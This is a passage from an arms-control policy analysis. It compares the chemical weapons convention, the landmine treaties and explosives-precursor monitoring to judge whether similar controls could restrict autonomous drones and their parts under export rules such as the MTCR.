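| Amount that opens a site to routine inspection | Any declared facility | Ten times the declaration level | More than 200 tonnes a year |
| Exports to non-members | Banned | Banned since 2000 | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

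The general purpose criterion extends the ban to chemicals that are not on the schedules. A chemical is exempt only if it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

Chlorine appears in no schedule because waterworks and factories everywhere use it, but a government that fills bombs with it has made a chemical weapon. In 2020 the Executive Council asked Syria to declare its sarin and any chlorine it did not hold for permitted purposes.

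Tear gas shows how hard it can be to check what a chemical will be used for. Police may use it against rioters, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), the organisation has issued three reports in which laboratories confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukrainian investigators collected near the front line. The reports did not establish who had used it. Countries that hold tear gas for their police do not have to accept regular inspections of it, so nobody can verify beforehand that a crate of grenades will stay with the police. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), an Indian digest, relays a Dutch intelligence finding that Russian troops drop gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of their trenches.

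### From a declaration to an inspection

A British site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare this in advance, according to guidance from the UK's national authority for the convention (UKNA, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025). The government passes such figures to the OPCW, and after the year ends it also reports what its companies actually made.

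If the site makes more than 200 tonnes a year, the OPCW can select it for a routine inspection. Inspectors give five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. They compare the plant and its records with the declaration, and check that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 2 sites get 48 hours' notice, and inspections there can last up to four days. Inspectors at these sites also look for diversion, for instance by comparing what a plant bought with what it used, sold and has in stock.

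The OPCW also inspects plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapon agents or precursors. These plants accounted for 130 of the 200 industry inspections planned for 2025. The convention's controls therefore extend well beyond listed chemicals to factories capable of making weapon chemicals.

Trade rules put pressure on countries outside the convention to join. A non-member cannot lawfully buy Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals from a member, except in some weak mixtures. To buy a Schedule 3 chemical, its government must certify the end users, the quantity and the intended use, and promise not to re-export the goods. A country with a chemical industry had a commercial reason to join, because most of its suppliers and customers were already members.

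#### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. For other places, the convention has a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any location in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment, but it must let the team inside the agreed perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

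On the public record, no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did so might have to reveal how it got its information, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might expect a request against its own sites in return. The longer states go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile a first request would look.

States have preferred milder steps. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the same article of the convention to ask Sudan for clarification about alleged chemical attacks, and the governments began a dialogue under the Executive Council. The Technical Secretariat cannot take up such a case itself. Its director-general told members in November 2025 that it had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more about Sudan.

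### The OPCW's record

The convention has 193 members, and only four countries remain outside it. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of this. The OPCW verified the destruction of all of it, and few arms-control agreements have eliminated so much of a weapon under international inspection. The last item, a rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

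The figure covers only declared weapons. The OPCW reports documented cases of chemical weapons use in recent years in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom, among other places.

The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in 2025, 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which would return it to its pre-pandemic target. Members have declared roughly 5,000 sites open to routine inspection, so at 200 a year the average site would wait about 25 years for a visit. In practice, the OPCW visits riskier plants more often and many ordinary ones hardly at all. Inspectors took samples for analysis on only six missions in 2025.

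By November 2025, 131 of the convention's 193 members had adopted comprehensive legislation to carry it out, while the other 62 had partial laws or none. These gaps matter for purchases inside a country, which the convention's rules on foreign trade do not cover.

The system is also short of money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in an email that operational activities would pause in December. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

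### Aum Shinrikyo's front companies

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The cult bought chemicals through front companies that looked like ordinary businesses to the sellers. Most of the purchases took place inside Japan, so they did not require export licences.

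The convention was not yet in force at the time of the subway attack, and Japan ratified it only afterward. Japanese law did not specifically ban sarin production until April 1995. Aum's case is therefore a fair test of export controls but not of the convention. Those controls did not stop a well-funded group in an industrial country from buying what it needed at home.

Investigators had a better chance than licensing officers of detecting the cult's weapons work. In late 1994, several months before the subway attack, police found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound. If they had also looked into the front companies' purchases then, they might have seen that the orders made no sense for the businesses that placed them. End-use controls also depend on judging whether an order fits the buyer's business, though a seller who sees only one order may have little information to go on.

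Aum's greatest problem was production. It had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built plant, but it never achieved the mass production it had planned, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure. These production problems probably saved many more lives than any restriction on sales did. Drone builders face no comparable barrier between buying the parts and having a weapon. A group with hobbyist skills can build a working piloted drone from purchased motors, batteries and flight controllers, and then needs only an explosive. Autonomy is harder, but a commercial guidance module provides much of it.

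### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries removed the chemicals in 2014, and the OPCW has verified that all the chemicals and all 27 facilities have been destroyed.

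Assad's forces nevertheless kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in a 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In 2014, OPCW staff had begun to find gaps in Syria's declaration, and they eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. By May 2026 they had settled seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The remaining 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, only in 2021.

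Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved. Its teams have visited suspected sites, interviewed former weapons experts and copied thousands of pages of documents. At one site, they found buried barrels, and laboratories detected two chemical warfare agents in the samples. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

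The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The Syrian state news agency reported that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) adds that in early November a team found equipment that it believes was for producing or using chemical weapons.

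Russia disputes these findings. It told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and was assigning blame without an adequate investigation, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Because Russia was Assad's ally and Syria's new government has a reason to blame him, independent laboratory analysis and the captured documents are more persuasive than either government's statements. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), but Syria's ambassador to the organisation told Flatoff's magazine, Arms Control Today, that he does not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible.

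Prevention clearly failed in Syria, but the removal of some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals sharply reduced what Assad could use. Inspectors also knew fairly early that the declaration was wrong, because Syrian accounts did not match their samples and records. However, they were not free to search for the missing weapons until the government fell.

In twelve years of work, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, backed by a treaty and a Security Council resolution, could not establish how many chemical munitions were held by Syria, a mid-sized country. This is a discouraging precedent for counting drone parts on the basis of government declarations.

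### Novichok and the problem of unlisted agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a scientist in the programme, revealed it in 1992, shortly before the convention opened for signature, but the negotiators left the agents out of the schedules. Governments later had some reason to keep them out, because listing a chemical makes its structure public.

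In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok. Both survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after coming into contact with the poison in a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denies involvement. The OPCW had certified less than six months before the attack that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile.

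The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first change to the schedules and came 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. Since one entry can describe a whole family, a short amendment can cover many chemicals. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook, which India's authority, NACWC, publishes as the *Handbook on Chemicals*, includes 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals.

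Novichoks were already illegal as weapons before the amendment, because the general purpose criterion covers unlisted agents. The amendment added routine supervision through a duty to declare any production, limits on quantity and a ban on exports to non-members. Unlisted agents remained a problem. Within three months someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found traces of a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on any schedule.

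These were small-scale poisonings, and controls that failed to prevent them might still prevent an army from building an arsenal. An undeclared programme can make enough poison for a murder in a laboratory, but an army preparing for chemical war would need large plants, storage and training, which are easier to notice. This distinction is less helpful with drones, because a few dozen small armed drones could already seriously threaten an airport or a crowd, and a workshop that can build a few dozen can add staff and build hundreds.

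A drone control list would also go out of date much faster than the chemical schedules, because drone makers change radios, cameras and processors every few months, while chemists rarely invent a new class of nerve agent. Regulators could list families of parts, as the schedules do with chemicals, for example by setting performance thresholds instead of naming models. Developers could still design a part that falls just below a threshold, such as a thermal camera with slightly fewer pixels, so regulators would also need a general rule for unlisted parts.

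### How much of the restraint came from controls

Armies had doubts about chemical weapons long before anyone restricted precursors. Gas drifts with the wind, and masks and suits protect trained troops. During the Second World War, no agreement limited the supply of precursors to Britain, Germany or the United States, and all three had large stocks of gas, but they did not use it against one another on the battlefield. They feared retaliation, and many commanders doubted that gas was worth using.

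Stigma probably mattered too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and many people who had lived through the First World War found gas especially horrible. But Japan still used gas against Chinese troops, who could not reply in kind, and Iraq and Syria later used it against poorly protected opponents. This suggests that fear of retaliation and limited military value explain much of the restraint.

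The large destruction programmes also began for other reasons. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. The convention extended disarmament to other countries and gave everyone a way to verify it. That was a great achievement, but most of the 72,304 tonnes belonged to two governments that could have made more, so precursor controls do not explain why they disarmed.

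Precursor controls probably mattered more to newcomers. Iraq had to turn to brokers and build its own plants once its easiest suppliers began asking questions. Other governments may have looked at the cost and decided not to start, though it is very hard to prove why a country did not build a weapon. No routine inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. This could be because inspections deter companies from diverting chemicals, or because people with something to hide keep it away from declared plants.

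#### Which causes hold for drones

Autonomous drones do not share the limited military value of chemical weapons. Gas was of doubtful use against a prepared army, whereas Ukraine and Russia both rely on drones every day against soldiers who expect them. Jamming makes autonomy even more attractive. Any control therefore has to work against much stronger demand than precursor controls ever faced.

Machines that choose human targets, which the Red Cross wants to ban, might carry a stigma, but their parts are unlikely to. A firm that sold mustard-gas precursors to Iraq risked public disgrace as well as prosecution, while few people would be shocked that a company sells electric motors, even to an army.

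Having few relevant producers is the condition that comes closest to being met. Most of the precursors and equipment Iraq wanted came from countries that could coordinate fairly easily, and an informal arrangement, the Australia Group, was enough. Production of drone magnets and germanium is even more concentrated, but China dominates both and does not belong to the group. A similar group for drone parts would lack the most important supplier unless China joined, in which case it could affect many buyers, but Chinese policy would largely decide which ones.

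The convention's quantity thresholds would be hard to copy for drone parts. Thirty tonnes is a sensible reporting threshold for an industrial chemical because small lawful users fall well below it and a military programme would probably need a lot. Quantity separates lawful and military buyers of drone parts less clearly. If regulators exempted buyers of fewer than 1,000 motors a year, to spare schools, hobbyists and small firms, each exempt buyer could still build almost 250 four-motor drones a year. A much lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless customers.

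The general purpose criterion seems easier to transfer because it does not depend on a list. Alwardt, the arms-control researcher who proposed tracking critical combinations of drone components, saw it as a model for export controls. But the criterion relies on a prohibited purpose, and governments have banned chemical warfare but have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons. Until they do, a rule against holding parts "for autonomous weapons" would have no international prohibition to support it.

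Even if autonomous weapons were banned, the buyer's identity would reveal less than it does for chemicals. There are very few innocent explanations for an army secretly ordering tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor, because all but four countries have promised not to have chemical weapons. But an army that orders 400,000 motors is probably building 100,000 drones, which is lawful if people fly them. An official would have to know what the army plans to install after the motors arrive to tell whether software will choose the targets.

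## The record on landmines and improvised explosives

An anti-personnel mine resembles a crude autonomous weapon because it explodes when somebody steps on it or catches a tripwire, without a soldier choosing the victim. Mines are also cheap enough for most countries to make in large numbers. Governments have tried to restrain them with design rules and then with a ban, neither of which restricted the supply of parts. For homemade bombs, which militants build from fertiliser, telephones and wire, governments have instead tried to monitor who buys the ingredients. Homemade bombs are therefore the closest precedent for a weapon assembled from commercial goods.

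### Design rules and a ban

Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement on mines, includes rules on their construction. Deminers search mostly with metal detectors, which can miss a mine made almost entirely of plastic. The protocol therefore requires every anti-personnel mine to give a signal at least as strong as that of a single 8-gram piece of iron. An army can bring older plastic mines up to this standard by attaching metal before it lays them.

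The protocol also limits how long mines can stay dangerous if aircraft or artillery scatter them, or if soldiers lay them by hand outside a marked, fenced and guarded area. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could meet this standard and still leave 10 that could kill someone after four months.

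These rules were mild enough to attract countries that would not accept a ban, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. States could also delay the costlier changes for up to nine years, as China and Pakistan did. Members report to one another every year, but no inspectors visit. Outsiders cannot judge a mine's failure rate by looking at it, and little public evidence shows whether mines in service meet the limits.

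Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but the protocol's negotiators worked by consensus, so the heaviest users of mines could block it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, bypassed them in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments did so.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Countries cannot join with reservations. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and each member reports annually on both. Members can ask one another for explanations and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but the treaty has no routine inspections and no inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons.

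The ban covers only mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off. The American Claymore, which fires steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier watches the target and triggers it, but illegal if the soldier fits a tripwire. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to make the same distinction, allowing a device under human control and prohibiting the same device when it works by itself. Nobody inspects how armies set up their Claymores, so compliance depends on orders, training and the chance that a breach will leave evidence.

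### How well members kept the ban

The fullest record of compliance is Landmine Monitor, an annual report by the campaigners who pressed for the ban. The table combines summaries of the 2026 edition from Global Rift and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) with more detailed findings on production and trade from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

| Subject | Finding | Edition |
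|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | 94 countries have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all | 2026 |
| Producers | 12 countries listed, of which India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear active | 2025 |
| Trade | Two US transfers to Ukraine announced in late 2024; Iran advertised mines for export | 2025 |
| Recent use by governments | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine | 2026 |
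| Membership | 162 countries | 2026 |

The stockpile figure is the treaty's best result. It depends largely on what governments declared, so some could have hidden stockpiles, but members have also reported their own failures. Greece should have destroyed its mines by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, and ICBL-CMC found that both still had some in 2025. Another 62 members legally keep mines for training and research, usually fewer than 1,000 each.

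More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Twelve are still listed as producers, most of them because they have not promised to stop, not because there is evidence that they still make mines. The ban reduced production by persuading governments to close their own production lines, which worked because most mines came from arms factories that governments controlled. But a drone workshop can buy parts from civilian shops, and its government may not know that it exists.

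Legal trade had almost ended before the American transfers, which seem to have reversed a 1992 export moratorium. The US government defended the transfers partly by pointing out that the mines needed battery power and would become inert within two weeks at most, well within the protocol's limits. Such mines will be less dangerous to deminers than old ones, but their safer design also made it easier to justify supplying a weapon that Ukraine had promised never to acquire.

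About 35 countries remain outside the treaty, including China, India, Russia and the United States. The treaty seems to have influenced some of them anyway, since the United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. Russia and Myanmar, however, have used them extensively. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of using mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied.

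Casualty figures are a poor guide to compliance, because they include people who step on mines from earlier wars or pick up unexploded shells. Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 10% more than in 2024. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians returned to contaminated areas after Assad's fall. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, which is more worrying for the ban. Improvised mines still caused more casualties that year, 2,077.

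The Mine Ban Treaty clearly reduced the number of mines its members held and the number of countries making them, but it did not keep mines away from governments that refused to join.

### Five withdrawals and a suspension

No country had left the treaty until Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so in December 2025. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five are NATO members near Russia, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News. Their governments argued that Russia, their larger neighbour, had never accepted the ban and was laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. They wanted to be able to use mines too, to slow an invasion.

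The withdrawals were lawful. The treaty requires a departing member to explain its reasons and wait six months, and the other members have no power to reject the explanation. The only sanction available to them was to condemn the departures, which Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged them to do.

Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy one million domestically made mines for €100 million, or €100 each. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) adds that Poland and Finland together intend to produce millions. At that price, cost will not stop a rich country that has decided it needs mines.

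The ban did delay Finland's return to using mines. Its army destroyed about a million mines after the country joined the treaty and does not expect to have a full mine capability again until the end of 2027, nearly two years after the withdrawal took effect. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) describes a lasting effect on cooperation with Sweden. Sweden is still a member and interprets the treaty strictly, so its soldiers may not plan or carry out operations alongside Finnish mines, even though the two countries are allies and Swedish troops serve in NATO's forces in the region.

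Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the treaty, if a country is at war when its six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty until the conflict ended. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift.

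Canada, the United Nations and many lawyers reject Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty. The treaty contains no procedure for suspension, and its phrase "under any circumstances" was meant to cover war. It also delays withdrawal during a war, a rule that would be pointless if a member at war could suspend its duties at once. Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) relays the judgement of Mine Action Review, a research group, that Ukraine's attempt was unlawful and that its use of mines was a grave breach.

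Ukraine has a legal argument for suspending the mine ban treaty, but probably not a winning one. Treaty law lets a state suspend an agreement after a fundamental, unforeseen change in circumstances, and Ukraine did not expect a full-scale Russian invasion when it joined in 2005. But states that join a treaty about weapons of war can hardly claim that war was unforeseen. The moral case is more sympathetic, since Ukraine is being asked to keep to a treaty that Russia never joined.

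The difficulty would be greater for autonomous drones, because armies that rely on drones would be giving up something they value more than mines. A country that withdrew from a ban might also rearm much faster. Finland had to restart a production line because its mines were gone, but a country that gave up autonomous attack would presumably keep its piloted drones. It could restore the banned weapon by reinstalling software, perhaps within days if it had kept a tested version.

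### Customs officers and fertiliser

Armed groups do not sign treaties, so the Mine Ban Treaty has little direct influence over the people who make improvised mines. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British-based demining charity MAG, warns that growing use of these mines is adding to contamination in already contaminated areas. Governments have some influence over the shops, factories and ports that supply the ingredients.

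The World Customs Organization runs Programme Global Shield, through which customs services watch for 14 explosives precursors. They alert one another through a secure system when a shipment looks odd, for example because the importer has no obvious use for it. It began as a six-month trial in late 2010, with Interpol and the UN's drugs and crime office as partners, and the organisation soon made it permanent. The programme also trains officers and helps them test suspicious cargo. It bans nothing and requires no licences beyond those in national law.

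American officials credited the programme with seizures of more than 60 tonnes of chemicals and about 30 arrests by early 2012. Those are respectable results for an inexpensive, voluntary scheme, but nobody knows how much customs officers missed.

Afghanistan gives some idea of how hard it is to control bomb ingredients. Most of the homemade explosives used against foreign troops there were made from one kind of fertiliser, which Afghanistan banned in 2010. Smugglers brought it from Pakistan, where a single company made it in two factories. A regulator could hardly hope for fewer suppliers to control. Yet American officials estimated that the bombmakers needed less than 1% of the factories' output, and farmers had a legitimate use for the rest. Bomb incidents still rose after the ban, to over 16,000 in 2011 by the US military's count, though they might have risen further without seizures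 of the fertiliser.

Controls on drone magnets could face the same problem, because a small share diverted from a large lawful trade could supply many drones.

Global Shield also produced a warning that nobody used. In late 2010 Norwegian customs officers gave the security police a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish supplier. One of them was Anders Behring Breivik, whose order had cost about 120 kroner, less than $25. The police did not follow up on his name before July 2011, when Breivik bombed the government quarter in Oslo and then shot young people at a summer camp, killing 77 people in all.

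An official inquiry criticised the security police's handling of the tip but did not conclude that they could have prevented the attack. A tiny order from a man with no relevant record would be easy to dismiss. Breivik had also set up a farm business to make his purchase of several tonnes of fertiliser look normal, whereas customs noticed the small order. Monitoring only bulk purchases can therefore miss a patient buyer, but reporting every small purchase can give the police more names than they can check.

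### The European Union's rules for shops

The EU's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, restricts explosives precursors at the point of sale, whereas Global Shield monitors them at the border. Members of the public may not buy or possess chemicals on the regulation's stricter list above set concentrations, though governments may license some exceptions. Anyone may buy chemicals on its other list, but sellers must report suspicious transactions.

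A business can still buy the restricted chemicals, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use, and keep this information for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, whether or not the sale goes ahead. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the product is for, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Thefts and unexplained losses must also be reported.

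This is in effect an end-use control applied by shopkeepers. It works best when the seller knows the trade, since an experienced farm supplier can tell when an order makes no sense for a particular farm. It also burdens lawful customers fairly little, because most households never need the concentrated products and can buy weaker ones.

An earlier, looser regulation had applied since 2014, but the attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 still used homemade explosives. The EU tightened the regulation because governments had enforced it unevenly and many sellers did not know their duties. The effect of the newer rules is hard to measure. An increase in reports could mean that more people are trying to buy precursors, or only that shop staff have become better at recognising them. A fall in bombings could be due to the rules, to police work, or to attackers' growing preference for knives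 and vehicles.

The rules appear to raise the cost and risk of building a bomb and give the police some leads, but they do not prevent bombings altogether. They should work best against amateurs, who have no front company and few contacts.

### Tracing Islamic State's suppliers

Islamic State made bombs on a nearly industrial scale when it held territory in Iraq and Syria. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British-based organisation that documents weapons in war zones, spent 20 months studying where the parts came from. Its report, *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs*, appeared in February 2016. ("IED" stands for "improvised explosive device".)

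CAR's investigators worked with the Iraqi and Kurdish forces that were capturing Islamic State's workshops and clearing its bombs. They examined more than 700 components, including chemicals, detonators, cables and mobile phones, and photographed any serial or batch numbers. They then asked each manufacturer who had bought the item or batch, asked that buyer the same question, and continued until the records ended or someone did not cooperate.

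CAR traced the goods to 51 companies in 20 countries. Turkey had 13 of them, more than any other country, and India had seven. CAR found no evidence that these companies or their governments had sold anything directly to Islamic State. In most of the cases it could trace, a manufacturer had lawfully supplied a distributor in the region, and the goods later reached the group through smaller traders, sometimes within months.

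Export licensing did not keep components out of improvised bombs. Detonators and detonating cord from India needed government export licences, and the exporters had obtained them for shipments to Lebanon and Turkey. Phones and cables, which generally needed no licence, ended up in the same bombs. Licensing involved checks on the first buyer but not on later ones, and the goods were diverted further down the supply chain.

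The Turkish government did not cooperate with CAR's inquiries, so investigators could often establish that goods had entered Turkey but not who sold them on. The sample includes only what friendly forces captured and allowed CAR to see. CAR also could not trace components without markings, so the study may understate the role of suppliers who sold unmarked goods.

In the study, a small organisation without police powers reconstructed much of a supply network from batch numbers on cheap goods. This tracing did not cut off the supply. Islamic State lost its bomb factories mainly because it lost the cities they were in.

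CAR later found that a fairly small number of people and firms, several of them in southern Turkey, did much of the group's buying. Some placed orders far too large for the modest businesses they appeared to run. This is more encouraging for controls than a list of 51 companies, most of which could not have known where their goods would end up. A wholesaler can at least question an enormous order from a small shop.

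### Which lesson carries over

Monitoring bulk purchases is the most promising of these methods for drone parts if the aim is to hinder or trace buyers who have to hide, such as armed groups and the smugglers who supply armies under sanctions. If a trading company that sold furniture last year now wants 20,000 flight controllers, the order warrants an inquiry. Sellers could report such orders without anyone having to decide whether a flight controller is a weapon.

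Governments could copy much of the EU's system of identity checks, declarations of intended use, record-keeping and prompt reporting. Its restriction on sales to the public would be harder to copy. The EU can let households buy a dilute form of a chemical and reserve the concentrated form for businesses. Governments could set a similar threshold for thermal cameras, based on resolution, but not for ordinary motors, because a motor strong enough to lift a hobbyist's drone could also be used in a weapon.

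Monitoring does little to restrain an army that buys components openly with its government's approval. It could at best limit or delay drones, both piloted and autonomous, for buyers whom the supplying countries agree to refuse.

A ban would address autonomy directly, and the mine treaty shows that governments can ban one way of triggering a device while keeping the device itself. Many countries might give up weapons that find and attack people on their own, particularly if they do not expect to fight a major war soon. A ban would be worth having even if Russia and the United States stayed out. But the countries most likely to use such weapons would also be the most likely to refuse to join or to leave, and a member could keep nearly everything it needed to build them if it changed its mind.

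Design rules for mines are hard to apply to drones. An inspector with a detector can confirm that a mine contains metal, and the metal stays there. A rule that a drone must wait for a human command would probably be implemented only in software, which the owner could replace after the inspection. Self-destruction is also less relevant to a drone that flies for half an hour than to a mine that can lie in a field for decades, although it would help with drones that land and wait for a target.

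A more modest design rule could support the monitoring by requiring permanent markings on motors and circuit boards, with matching sales records. These might make drone parts traceable, just as batch numbers let CAR trace goods that cost a few dollars. Buyers could grind the markings off, and a determined arms maker probably would. But CAR found hundreds of marked components in the bombs of a group that had strong reasons to hide its suppliers.

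## Legal analysis: what today's export rules cover

Export law already restricts some drones and drone parts, so governments that wanted tighter controls could build on existing rules. This section tests how far those rules reach by applying them to a small FPV drone, a long-range attack drone like the Shahed, and the kind of general-purpose chip that runs a flight controller.

### How a control list works

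To use a control list, an exporter compares a product's technical properties with the entries and, if one matches, checks which destinations need a licence. American entries also give the government's reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which countries each reason applies to. A company can export a drone with a four-hour flight time to Canada without a licence, but needs a licence or a formal exception to export it to France.

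Most entries on national export control lists come from four groups of states: the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members agree on the wording and copy it into their own lists. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks which group an entry came from.

The EU takes time to copy changes from international control lists into its own. Its November 2025 list follows Wassenaar's lists of December 2024 and an MTCR annex of March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

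A control's wording can affect its scope as much as its numerical thresholds do. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), a part is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A part that is "designed or modified" for a missile may also have other uses. The broadest phrase, "usable in", covers anything suitable for the purpose, even if it was not adapted for it. The annex gives the example of military-specification memory circuits, any of which could work in a guidance system.

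Anyone drafting a list of drone parts to control would have to choose among these phrases. "Specially designed" would exclude every motor that also works in civilian camera drones, while "usable in" would cover nearly every small motor on sale.

### The missile regime's two thresholds

The MTCR dates from 1987 and originally focused on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Hayes (2025) points out in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* that the MTCR is not binding. David Hayes, an export-control consultant, wrote the report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies together with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which traced Islamic State's bomb parts.

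Category I covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. Category II includes drones that can fly 300 km with any smaller payload, as well as a long list of components and materials. Governments decide on these case by case, and a drone below both thresholds is outside the regime, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain. (BIS is the US Bureau of Industry and Security.)

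The Shahed 136 has a reported range of up to 2,000 km, but analysts usually put its warhead at only 50 to 90 kg, so it belongs in Category II. Range under the annex is the one-way distance a drone can fly with full tanks and the most economical flight profile, regardless of any limit set by the radio link. Officials must also consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload. A drone that carries 400 kg for 1,000 km might carry 500 kg over a shorter distance and so belong in Category I.

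The MTCR's thresholds therefore cover the Shahed, but they did not stop Russia from using it in Ukraine. Iran does not belong to the regime. A 2015 UN Security Council resolution used the regime's list to restrict missile-related trade with Iran, and those restrictions were still in force when Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in autumn 2022. Russia, a partner in the regime since 1995, then set up its own production. A control on finished drones can do little once the buyer has a factory, so any further restraint would have to come from controls on parts. Very few of the parts that CAR examined in Shaheds appear to have met the regime's thresholds.

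An FPV drone carries a kilogram or two for perhaps 10 or 20 km, far below the threshold for either category. The annex mentions autonomous flight in one entry for complete drones, but that entry covers only drones with a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres, and it applies equally if a person controls the drone beyond the range of sight. A large crop sprayer can therefore need a missile-technology licence when an FPV drone used against tanks does not. This makes sense for a regime concerned with chemical and biological attack, but it does not help control machines that choose their own targets.

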